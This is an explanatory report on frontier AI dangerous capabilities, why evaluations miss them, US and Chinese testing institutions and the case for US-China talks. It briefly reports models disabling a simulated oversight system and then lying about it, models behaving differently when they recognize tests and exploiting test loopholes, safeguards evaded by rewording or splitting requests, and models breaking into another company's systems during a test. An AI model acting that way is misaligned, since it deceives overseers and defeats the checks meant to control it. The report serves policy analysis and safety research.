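# Dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models and the case for US-China dialogue

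## Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and how they are tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write prose and computer code, solve mathematical problems and, once developers connect them to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of their abilities are hazardous. A dangerous capability is one that could cause or greatly assist large-scale harm, and developers sometimes discover one only after training the model. Companies in the United States and China build the leading models, so the two governments now have to decide whether to discuss dangerous capabilities with each other.

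In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier models by what they can do. They set no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training, and they expect the boundary to move as the technology changes. They wrote the report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, with contributors including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. It does not cover military uses.

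### From training data to release

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces in response to a given input. Developers do not write these numbers by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages, which overlap in practice, by which developers arrive at the weights and turn the result into a product.

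Developers first collect and clean training data from across the internet. In pre-training, a program shows the model billions or trillions of examples from this data and adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. In post-training, people rate the base model's answers, or software checks whether its calculations or programs are correct, and the training process rewards good answers. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse some requests.

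Next, developers build a system around the model, with a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful text, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan, remember and use tools. A model that can use scaffolding to pursue a goal over many steps is an AI agent. Developers then release the system to their company's own staff, to customers or to everyone. After release, they watch how people use the system and keep updating it.

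Developers test models at several points in this sequence. They alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications, then test again before release. By then, staff may already be using the model where no one outside the company can see it. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares model testing to the crash-testing of cars but points out that the comparison fails after release, when developers update models and users discover new capabilities in them.

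Training of this kind produces general skills, which can be used for good or harm. A programmer who wants to repair a software flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both have to find it first, and a model that is good at reading code can help either of them. Developers can remove some hazardous material from the training data, though this may weaken useful abilities. They can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad refusals hamper defenders who need the same help as attackers.

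### Capabilities, propensities, safeguards and harms

Three examples recur in the debate. A model could find a flaw in widely used software and write the code for a cyberattack that exploits it. A model could guide someone without specialist training through making a biological weapon. A model could evade monitoring and copy itself to other computers, which could lead to loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it.

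Developers and governments run evaluations to find out whether a model has such an ability. An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a model can do or tends to do. CyberGym, for example, is a benchmark of hacking skill. Testers give the model a real program with a known flaw, and the model has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The testers then run the program on that input and check whether the flaw was triggered, which requires no subjective grading. Repeating this over many programs gives a score.

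The score needs careful reading. Setting off a flaw that someone has already found is one step in an attack, and Bengio and colleagues note that most cyber evaluations test isolated skills of this sort. Results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code also transfer poorly to targets whose code an attacker can't see. The choice of test matters a good deal too. In 2025 one AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students and solved nothing at all in a professional one. (Models have improved greatly since then.)

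Scores also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, further training or more computing time, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation leaves an evaluation gap, the difference between what tests have shown a model can do and what it can do. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" more broadly, for any failure of pre-release tests to predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Many of their examples are of the opposite case, in which models score well and then do worse in practice.

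A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to make it, while a propensity is something it tends to do. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it when questioned. The researchers were testing propensity, since they wanted to know whether the models would do this, given that they could. Because the instruction was extreme, the result is weak evidence of how often a model would behave like that in ordinary use.

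Safeguards are measures that stop users from reaching a dangerous capability, such as refusals, filters and restricted access. A model that refuses to write attack code still has the ability to write it, and users can sometimes get at that ability by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Actual harm also requires a person who wants to do damage, access to the model, and a target with weak defenses. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means that person has. A model that repeats what is already in a textbook gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help a novice trying to make a biological weapon, although nobody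 had shown that the models brought such a weapon any closer.

### Weights, outputs and chips

Much of the diplomatic dispute concerns how abilities spread from one developer, or one country, to another.

The most direct route is publication. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. This greatly benefits researchers and poorer countries, which can study and adapt a system that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. But users can also remove the safeguards with further training, on private computers where the developer can't see it. The developer also can't recall the weights once people have copied them. Some analysts therefore judge each release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues point out that this approach can miss a large increase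 in risk that builds up through a series of small ones.

Distillation is training one model, the "student", to imitate another, the "teacher", using the teacher's outputs. The developer needs only those outputs, so the method can work even if the teacher's weights are secret. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation can't advance the frontier by itself, because it needs a better model to copy, but it helps other developers catch up cheaply. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of how the US and Chinese governments organize AI policy, lists the distillation of American models among the grievances that make it hard for the two sides to discuss cyber risks.

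Export controls are legal limits on selling or supplying technology abroad. The American controls that matter most here cover advanced AI chips, because pre-training needs many of them. Controls can also cover models. Asia Society describes a 2026 order under export rules that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that adversaries could get around its safeguards.

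Chip controls are meant to lengthen the capability lag, the time one country's or group's models take to match the best models elsewhere. Distillation and open weights tend to shorten it. This is why chip controls keep coming up in discussions of safety. According to Singer, the Chinese delegation to the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, wanted the controls lifted, while the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" bargain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that when Washington proposed in September 2026 a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, chip controls were not part of the talks.

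### Who builds and who tests

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These three signed a White House accord on AI safety with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The main developers in China include Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, and many of them have open weights.

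The government side is harder to map. The table draws on Asia Society's account and adds changes since it appeared.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Commerce Department's AI center; Energy Department's nuclear security agency, for nuclear and radiological risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Security and intelligence | National Security Agency (NSA); cybersecurity agency (CISA); National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
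| Say over release | Voluntary government access before release | Cyberspace Administration, which registers generative AI services |
| Industry and trade | Commerce Department; White House science office | Industry and commerce ministries; the state planning commission (NDRC) |
| Diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Foreign ministry; Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade talks with Washington |
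| Political direction | White House AI task force | Senior party leaders and the commissions they run |

The deepest American expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ("Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official name for all artificial intelligence since September 2026; elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability.) By May 2026 the center had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But it can't license a model or block its release.

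The center's political position is also weak. Asia Society writes that the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, and that in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a request that officials at the center report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the center's independence.

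Other parts of the government have more influence, though most have less experience testing models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a classified benchmark for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models" and gave the NSA a central role, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government may get up to 30 days with a model before release. The framework is voluntary, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), and focuses on cyber risks. The AI task force came later and adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The six companies in the accord have promised the task force they will hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs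 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They face no penalty if they miss the date.

China differs in that regulatory power and testing expertise sit in different institutions. The Cyberspace Administration has real power over what reaches the public, since developers of large language models must pass security assessments and register their services, but its background is in online content and data. The testing expertise is in research institutes, many of which belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does no testing itself. Some of their work is serious. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called the results of Shanghai AI Laboratory's extreme-risk evaluations similar to his company's. The national cybersecurity standards committee also publishes a risk framework, whose third version, from September 2026, has a part on AI agents.

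Asia Society says both governments have an "expertise-authority gap". Neither has a single body that combines the skill to evaluate a model with security authority, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic reach and access to the top leadership. The analysis predates the September accord, and the task force may since have brought American testers closer to decision-makers. But the task force has not given anyone the legal right to hold back a dangerous model, and if the center's staff answer to the White House, Chinese counterparts may find their technical judgments harder to trust.

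### The argument for talking

Singer's commentary, written on the eve of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, contains in brief the case that most advocates of dialogue make. The case has four steps, three premises and the conclusion drawn from them:

1. Hazardous abilities can appear in a model before anyone has measured them.
2. The effects of those abilities cross borders.
3. Both countries will have models with such abilities.
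4. So the two governments should talk.

Singer argues that dangerous capabilities have already arrived, because Claude Mythos and other models found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, while testing methods were still immature. People who accept this still disagree about how large the surprises are and how much they would shrink with better elicitation. The claim that the risks cross borders is the least contested, since attackers can use a model against targets in any country. The damage they do depends on the targets' defenses, which some researchers think matter more than the model. China is also widely expected to reach a given level of capability, but people disagree about when it will and whether the United States can use the time before then.

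The conclusion draws the most dissent, partly because "talk" can mean several things. It can mean a Track II dialogue, in which experts from the two countries meet unofficially. It can mean a confidence-building measure, a limited step such as a notification or an exchange of information, meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Or it can mean binding limits, which would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its commitments. Singer wants a narrow conversation about testing methods that leaves out sensitive biological knowledge. Critics doubt that talks could be kept that narrow, or that anyone could check whether the other side kept its promises. Asia Society has a more practical worry, that the approval of two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies that can test models and follow through on decisions.

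## Why a model's abilities can outrun the tests

Singer's case for talks starts from the premise that a dangerous ability can appear in a model before anyone has measured it. This can happen even when the developer is careful. Before training, developers can predict how well a model will perform overall, but they can rarely predict which specific abilities it will have. After training, their tests can miss an ability for several unrelated reasons.

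### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

During pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how poor the predictions are. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add resources, and researchers describe the pattern with formulas known as scaling laws. The most widely used is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the two fractions shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate E and the other four values from smaller models, so a developer can estimate the loss of a very expensive model from cheap ones.

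But loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and governments want to know about specific abilities, such as whether a model can write working attack code. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) compared predicting loss to predicting seasonal averages, and predicting a specific ability to predicting daily weather. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, an early family of OpenAI models. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The researchers warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

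*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and collected dozens of examples. One was a test of whether a model understands a word in context, on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the major changes they had proposed, and it beat chance, which showed that the developers had misdiagnosed the failure.

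### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. For example, if a model must get all 50 steps of a task right to pass, and it gets each step right with probability p, it passes with probability p⁵⁰, assuming its errors are independent.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
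|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 0.5% |
| 0.95 | about 8% |
| 0.99 | about 61% |

Step accuracy rises by just nine percentage points, but a researcher who counts only finished tasks sees one model that almost never finishes the task and a later one that usually does.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

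This is strong evidence about the published examples, but it is less reassuring about dangerous abilities, because harm often depends on finishing the whole task. An exploit with one wrong step out of 50 may do nothing, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to a defender.

The objection does point to a better way of forecasting, which is to measure accuracy on individual steps and use it to calculate the success rate on whole tasks. But small errors in the estimated step accuracy can produce large errors in the forecast. A forecaster who expects a step accuracy of 0.97 will predict success on about 22% of whole tasks, but the actual rate would be 8% at a step accuracy of 0.95 and 61% at 0.99. Real steps also aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and for a new kind of attack nobody may know what the steps are. The researchers also said explicitly that they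 were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

Later work found some jumps that better scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two exam-style benchmarks, models began to improve only after their loss had fallen below a certain level. This threshold remained when the researchers switched to scores that give partial credit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified a further obstacle, which is that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. On one science benchmark, the probability a model gave to the right answer closely tracked training compute for about 90% of questions. Once the researchers compared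 that probability with those of the wrong options, as a multiple-choice test does, the figure fell to 40%, and partial credit did not restore it.

Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, varying only the random starting point between runs of the same size. At some sizes the models split into two groups, with few in between. One group could add numbers longer than any in the training data, and the other could not. The split remained when they used a continuous score, and larger models were more likely to be in the successful group.

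In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten copies of a language model at each of five sizes during training. The ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared abruptly, at a different point in each copy, and some of the smaller copies never acquired it. The researchers then gave a version of a model from just before the jump a few of the attention patterns (which determine what earlier words a model draws on) from just after it. The earlier version gained most of the ability at once. A model that fails a test may therefore be one small change away from passing it.

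The largest models in that experiment had 410 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model. At the two largest sizes, all ten copies learned the pattern task, so luck may matter less as models grow. But a frontier developer can't afford to train the same model ten times to check.

### What a failed test leaves open

Once a model exists, testers can measure its abilities directly. A model that passes a test can do that task under those conditions, but a failure shows only that the testers' way of getting it to do the task didn't work. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do at that task with better elicitation. It isn't a lower bound on harm, since skill in a test may not carry over to a real target. Testing abilities one at a time can also understate what a model makes possible, because several moderate abilities can add up to effective action when someone combines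 them in a suitable workflow, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

The 50-step task shows how much elicitation can change a result. A model with a step accuracy of 0.90 completes the task about 0.5% of the time. Suppose someone connects it to a tool that reliably detects when a step has failed, and lets the model retry that step once. If the second try is independent of the first, the chance of failing a step twice is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Step accuracy rises to 0.99 and success on the whole task rises to 61%, without any change to the model itself.

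In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving models more computing power during a test. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. They ran up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. They let each model use far more tokens than usual, had it summarize its earlier work when it ran short of memory, and allowed it to submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain across models, in points, when the token budget was raised from the top of the usual range to the larger amount.

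| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Most newer models |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
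| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Hacking puzzles | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Long simulated cyberattack | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

More computing power barely helped in medicine and software engineering. It helped a good deal in mathematics and expert knowledge, though the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The hacking result matters most for safety. All ten models were still improving at hacking when the testers stopped, so even an expert government team, using deliberately simple methods, did not find the limit of the models' abilities. Newer models generally scored higher with large computing budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with a small fixed budget may understate the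 abilities of each new generation by more than those of the last.

These scores count a task as solved if any of the submitted answers is right. When the researchers counted only a model's first or last answer, in runs where it got no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fairer count depends on the hazard. A hacker can run an exploit, see whether it works and throw away the failures. Someone trying to make a pathogen gets slower, more expensive and more ambiguous feedback, so a model that is right once in ten attempts is much less useful to them.

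Elicitation continues after release, with many more people taking part. Users write better prompts and build new scaffolding, and users of open-weight models can train them further. Testers can check only for abilities they have thought of, and Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to ask about them. Their example was a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

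### Rare successes

Some abilities work only occasionally, and small tests tend to miss them. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in one attempt out of 1,000. A tester who runs 100 trials has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failures on the same task. Most evaluations make far fewer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues made five per task, and in one analysis they credited a model with a task only if it succeeded at least twice, to rule out lucky successes. This is sensible when comparing models, but one lucky success could be enough for a hacker.

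The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If a model fails for the same reason every time, 5,000 attempts are no better than one. It also assumes the attacker can easily recognize a success, which again makes rare successes a bigger worry in hacking than in biology.

### Saturation and test recognition

Many safety tests are useful because they are easier than the dangerous tasks they stand in for. If a model can't answer written questions about laboratory technique, it probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, so a low score is reassuring. A score near the top doesn't show that the model could help make a weapon, since laboratory work is harder than written questions, but testers can no longer rule it out. In 2025, several developers could not rule this out for some of their models and added safeguards to them.

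Bengio and colleagues note that a saturated benchmark also stops distinguishing between models. Evaluators respond by writing harder and longer tests. Performance on long tasks depends more on the token budget, so good elicitation matters more for the new tests.

Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, behave differently when they do, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A test that finds no problem may therefore show only how the model behaves during testing.

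### Slow tests and fast releases

The most informative tests are often the slowest. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to recruit people, give some a model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a large study of this kind can take months to plan, run and analyze, while frontier models advance from week to week. By the time the results are in, the developer may have replaced the model. The American government may get 30 days with a model before release, which is enough time for automated tests but not for a large uplift study.

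Even automated tests take a lot of computing power if testers want to elicit a model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues allowed five attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of almost 18 billion tokens per model. A company close to a release date has good reasons to test less thoroughly.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Two papers from 2023 drew policy conclusions from these technical problems. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once they have deployed it, and that capabilities then spread to others. It called for governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have the power to enforce compliance. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Shevlane,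 Farquhar and colleagues, focused on testing. It proposed that developers test models for both dangerous capabilities and a propensity to use them, and let the results guide decisions about training, release and security.

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several of these frameworks contain if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular level of capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar structure in the European Union's code of practice, in laws in California and New York, and in a voluntary Chinese framework. It recommends that China make such policies compulsory.

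The 2023 papers had offered testing as an answer to unexpected capabilities, but by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues doubted that the tests were reliable enough. In the leading international assessment, they listed the growing difficulty of pre-release testing among the main developments of the past year and warned that dangerous capabilities might go undetected.

This doubt worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may not have it until a disaster happens. With biological weapons, for example, acting early means restricting models that also help vaccine researchers, based on written tests that may be poor predictors of laboratory work. If governments wait, the models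 will be in general use while the uplift studies are still under way.

If-then commitments should ease this dilemma, because a developer decides in advance how it will respond to a given trigger. But the trigger is usually a test result, so the commitments share every weakness of the tests. If poor elicitation hides an ability, the trigger is never met and the developer never carries out the planned response.

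The two mistakes also differ in how easily anyone can undo them. A government can repeal a bad rule, though perhaps slowly. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore much stronger before an open-weight release than before a release through a company's own website.

### Can developers forecast dangerous abilities?

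People who think surprises are manageable have some good arguments. The most ambitious is that developers could forecast specific abilities before training, as they already forecast loss. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, that recommends using scaling laws for this.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often performance on specific tasks improves predictably with scale. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, they found smooth, predictable improvement on 18, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped. The pattern for a given task could also change with the experimental set-up. On a test of common sense, scores for one research group's models followed a clean trend, while scores for another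 group's rose and fell. The data came from fairly small models and ordinary benchmarks, and Lourie and his coauthors say better techniques may solve the problem.

Researchers have made some progress since. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even in tiny models, provided that researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. They also rely on evidence that two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. A developer could therefore forecast abilities from loss in principle, but in practice developers change their data from one model to the next and then add a great deal in post-training. Lourie and colleagues also caution that small errors compound when researchers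 extrapolate to larger models.

Looking inside a model may give earlier warning of new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes how researchers used an internal precursor to predict when a model would develop "induction heads", components that help it to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The forecasts met criteria the researchers had set in advance. But induction heads had been studied for years, so the researchers knew what to look for. Nobody has yet identified a comparable precursor for an ability such as planning a cyberattack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that individual capabilities can't be predicted by extrapolation when they emerge suddenly.

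Forecasts of behavior have done worse. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers asked frontier models to predict from training data whether a model would become misaligned. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A purpose-built system that split the question into parts was more useful, and its forecasts helped filter out problematic data. However, these results concern models' tendencies and provide little evidence about how well their capabilities can be predicted.

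Testers can forecast rare failures by scoring how close a model comes to failing on each test input, then extrapolating from the worst scores to the much larger number of inputs the model will receive after release. These forecasts can be badly wrong when the test set lacks some rare kind of input that users will later supply. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used this method on real prompts marked as toxic to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They got better forecasts by training language models of up to 8 billion weights to fail more predictably.

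*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a shortcut that would save months on uplift studies. Researchers would use existing studies to estimate how uplift varies with public benchmark scores, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. But the estimates would come from older, weaker models, and they may not hold for the new models that matter most, which are those that differ from the older ones.

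Forecasting works well for loss, and fairly well for some ordinary tasks and one well-understood mechanism. It can help a developer decide where to look, but it isn't yet good enough to justify skipping a test.

### Safety margins, staged release and repeated tests

The other replies allow for forecasts that turn out wrong. One is to leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. The Shanghai framework has "yellow lines", early warnings that call for extra protection, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on development or release. The European code asks developers to define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it.

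The 50-step task suggests that test scores are a poor guide to how wide the margin should be. Suppose a developer sets its yellow line at 10% success on the whole task and its red line at 50%. A model crosses that gap when its accuracy on each step rises from about 95.5% to 98.6%, which may take only one new version or better scaffolding. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra computing power added about 12 points on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others, so no single margin would suit them all. A developer would do better to set a separate margin for each hazard and to express it partly in terms of effort, for instance by requiring a model to stay below the line even with ten times the usual token budget. Outsiders can't easily check such choices. Bengio and colleagues say that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release.

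Staged release, which means giving a model to a small group first and to everyone later, can reveal rare abilities while the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. If 1,000 trusted users each make ten serious attempts at something, they will almost certainly turn up an ability that works once in 1,000 tries. But those users have to look for the dangerous ability and report what they find, and criminals may be more inventive. There is much less experimental evidence on staged release than on forecasting, so the case for it rests mainly on this reasoning.

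Someone also has to be able to stop the rollout. Qiao and colleagues recommend that those responsible for a system keep the option of rolling it back or shutting it down where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting risks and controlling deployment.

Repeated testing has the best direct support. The UK AI Security Institute tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the later one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, which a single early test would have missed. The European code calls for lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development or a wider group of users. McFadyen and colleagues' findings suggest that a large fall in the price of computing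 power should also be a trigger, because it lets ordinary users afford as much computing as only well-funded testers could before.

Repeating a test is most useful while the developer can still restrict access to the model. Once the weights are public, defenders can use the results only to learn what to prepare for.

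## What models did in 2026 before their abilities were understood

A developer that finds a dangerous ability early can still decide who gets to use it. Anthropic was able to do this in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, before OpenAI understood what they could do.

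### What Anthropic found in Mythos

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published when it announced the model on April 7, early signs in training pointed to very high general ability. So, for the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking an early version's behavior before letting staff use it widely. It passed, and staff began using it on February 24. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

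Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning skills. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), which summarized a technical post by the company, adds that the ability came from general improvements and not from explicit security training. Outsiders can't check this account without seeing how Anthropic trained the model, but it is consistent with the model's scores on a range of ordinary coding tests, which were the highest yet. If this account is right, a developer can't prevent the ability by leaving hacking out of its training plans, and any company in the US or China whose models keep improving at coding should expect them to develop it.

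Anthropic's models improved abruptly at exploiting software flaws. Its previous best model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but wrote working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. However, the test left out several of the browser's defenses, and almost every success in Anthropic's formal version of the test relied on the same two flaws. When testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it.

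In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed much of this with its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It never finished a second simulation involving industrial equipment. In May, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones six times in ten and the industrial simulation three times in ten.

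These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it network access at the start. The institute therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### How far ahead of expectations it was

The AI Security Institute had been tracking the length of hacking task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of just under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of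 the longest tasks every time, so the institute could no longer tell where the model's limit was.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when the company announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Anthropic had discovered the ability by having the model look for new flaws in real software. Academic researchers soon published harder tests, including ExploitGym, which contains 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed. With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15.

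In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

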